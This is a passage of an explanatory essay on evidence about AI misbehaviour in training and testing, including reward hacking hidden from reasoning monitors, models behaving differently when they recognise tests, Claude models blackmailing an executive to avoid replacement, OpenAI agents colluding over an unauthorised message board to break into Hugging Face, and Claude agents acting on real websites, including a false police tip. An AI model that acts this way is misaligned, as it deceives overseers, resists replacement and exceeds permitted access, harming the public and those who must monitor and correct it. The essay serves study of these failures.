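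Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kind of coding tasks they tested. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises, probably because they mentioned honesty so often. OpenAI's customers also never use a model without safety training, though it is not clear that such training would remove the problem. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns the same score as one that has good motives, so the training has nothing to correct.

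Teun van der Weij and colleagues (2026) proposed an explanation for such trends in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Their mathematical framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. In a simplified example with invented numbers, training gives 1,000 rewards, and a habit becomes 1 per cent more common each time it earns one. The habit of working out what the grader wants succeeds on every task but starts out 1,000 times rarer than habits that suit one kind of task.

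- With one kind of task, both habits earn 1,000 rewards, so working out what the grader wants stays 1,000 times rarer.
- With ten kinds of task, each specialised habit earns only 100 rewards and grows 2.7-fold. Working out what the grader wants still earns 1,000 and grows about 21,000-fold, which makes it nearly eight times as common as any specialised habit.

*Physics of RL*, a post about a toy model of the same question, finds a similar pattern. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start. The o3 results are consistent with this prediction but do not test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run and did not vary how diverse the training was. Developers usually make training more varied so that good behaviour will carry over to new situations. If the prediction is right, doing so could also make reward-seeking dominate.

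### A penalty that hid the failure

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score by an unintended shortcut) had accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

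During the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If those signs track the true number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the model's reasoning would have thought hacking was declining. Wentworth's software executive, who paid developers to reduce the number of error messages, made the same mistake.

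Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made the first model stop mentioning them. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any released model, so the figures may not apply to larger runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

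### Whether models recognise a test

Soares worried that a mock dictator would behave well because he knew people were watching. Current models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. People scored 92 per cent, and guessing would give 50.

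AI models can behave very differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96 per cent of the scenarios. In one version, Anthropic asked the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, since something else in a run could have affected both.

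In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by altering the models' written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested. The models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming, when their reasoning included such remarks than when it did not.

A model's reasoning doesn't always show whether it has recognised a test. Højmark and colleagues cite a study in which Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. The study found signs that the model was tracking a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Models can also recognise tests designed to catch them. When researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.5 directly that its grader and its user had different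 preferences, it treated this as a test and sided with the user. This was one reason the researchers used invented documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt.

### Good behaviour that carried over

Schoen and colleagues also report one of the clearest cases of good behaviour carrying over to new situations. They trained two OpenAI models to read rules against covert action and reason about them before acting, then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. The training also made the models mention more often that they were being tested, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

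Anthropic's work on blackmail shows that such progress can be real but limited to one kind of failure. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards stopped blackmailing people in these tests. Later case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog note the improvement but describe new failures in a wider range of simulated workplaces, where agents altered records, hid a code change or coached a human colleague. In July 2026, Haiku 4.5 itself sent the police a made-up tip about a murder.

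### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was also testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents on isolated virtual computers and switched off many of its usual safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full ability. The agents found ways to communicate with one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

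Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They soon found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by the attack. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, while others refused.

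The dates come mostly from a technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to a test run whose agents were using a message board. They advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared system. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew of |
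| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security breach |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part |

Someone at OpenAI had therefore noticed the behaviour more than six weeks before the attack. But the managers responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. As at Three Mile Island, people had seen the precursor, but the warning did not reach those who needed it.

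The delay also affected the model itself. OpenAI was training the model mainly responsible for the attack during the weeks when agents were already using the first message board. OpenAI later reviewed that training and found that unauthorised communication and complicated cheating had become more common as the run went on. The training had rewarded some of the cheating, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to behave the same way during the tests.

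Both companies survived the incident. The agents took some private data and internal credentials from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. OpenAI shut down the model, locked away its weights (the numbers that make the model work), and paused reinforcement learning on models it planned to release. It now isolates its test computers more strictly and requires automatic monitoring of models' reasoning in training and tests that involve tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop and report when a task is impossible.

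### How much OpenAI's corrections prove

OpenAI reports that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the monitoring on records of a known incident, after using what it learned from that incident to improve the monitoring. An unfamiliar incident would be harder to catch. Google's experience with the accidental penalty suggests that such monitoring could also become less reliable if training discourages models from describing their misconduct.

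OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack the test infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. That is a large improvement on average, but it could still leave some attackers among the tens of thousands of agents that METR says OpenAI launched in these tests. If 5 per cent of 20,000 agents would attack the infrastructure, a hundredfold reduction would cut their number from 1,000 to ten. Even a few can matter, since a single agent had set up the main message board. The result also shows that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on its surroundings, which makes any one set of tests a weaker guide to other conditions.

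The causes are only partly known. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 very long transcripts. There was too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised what it was doing, though always on a small scale. Their remit did not include the earlier events in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally they would also retrain models without parts of that data, to see which parts caused the behaviour.

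### Claude's actions on real systems

Anthropic's incidents were mostly less serious but took longer to discover. On 30 July it disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. In August, staff collecting material for METR found a fourth case, from January. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

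In all four cases, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake connected it to the real internet. The belief that nothing was real may have made the model less careful, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. The same conduct would have been harmless if the simulation had worked as intended.

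The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5, also with safeguards off. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI no longer allows internet access by default.

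In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some involving US government websites. Claude had submitted sensitive forms, accessed data it was not supposed to have and evaded limits on its tools. The company considers the real-world effects minimal.

The false murder tip was one of these cases. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for tips about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted an invented sighting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The website marked the tip as spam, so it never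 reached detectives. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in the week of its October report, more than eleven weeks after the model submitted it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

By then Anthropic had already introduced a program, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet, blocks the action and alerts a person. This program would not necessarily stop a model from filling in a form on a website it had permission to visit. After the October cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing its training, because in most of these cases the model worked around a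 restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task.

### Learning while people can still switch the system off

People noticed and survived each of these failures, worked out at least part of the cause, and changed what they did. Christiano expected this kind of trial and error, and the incidents are evidence against the view that serious misconduct will stay hidden until AI systems can take over. Researchers now have more than a thousand transcripts of agents cooperating against their developers' wishes, from models too weak to do irreparable harm.

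One correction in the same record failed almost at once. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI blocked the routes its agents had used, and by 8 July the agents had found new ones. Its staff had fixed the faults they knew about, but the model still tended to look for such faults. The later corrections are broader and include changes to training. They will need to work for more capable models, and a few months without a known failure would be weak evidence that they do, because the four Claude break-ins show that a failure can go unnoticed for more than half a year.

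A longer record of incidents would still leave out the most important case, a system that people cannot switch off. OpenAI could stop the tests, lock away the model and take weeks to study what had happened, because the agents were trying to pass a test and had no means of preventing OpenAI from doing so. In a critical try, the system would be able to prevent such a response.

Before testing a new model, developers could write down how often they expect it to cheat, hide its reasoning or leave its assigned task, and under what conditions. If their predictions held for several generations in a row, including in situations unlike those in training, there would be more reason to trust their predictions for the next model. The o3 experiment suggests that such predictions need to allow for changes within a single training run as well as between models.
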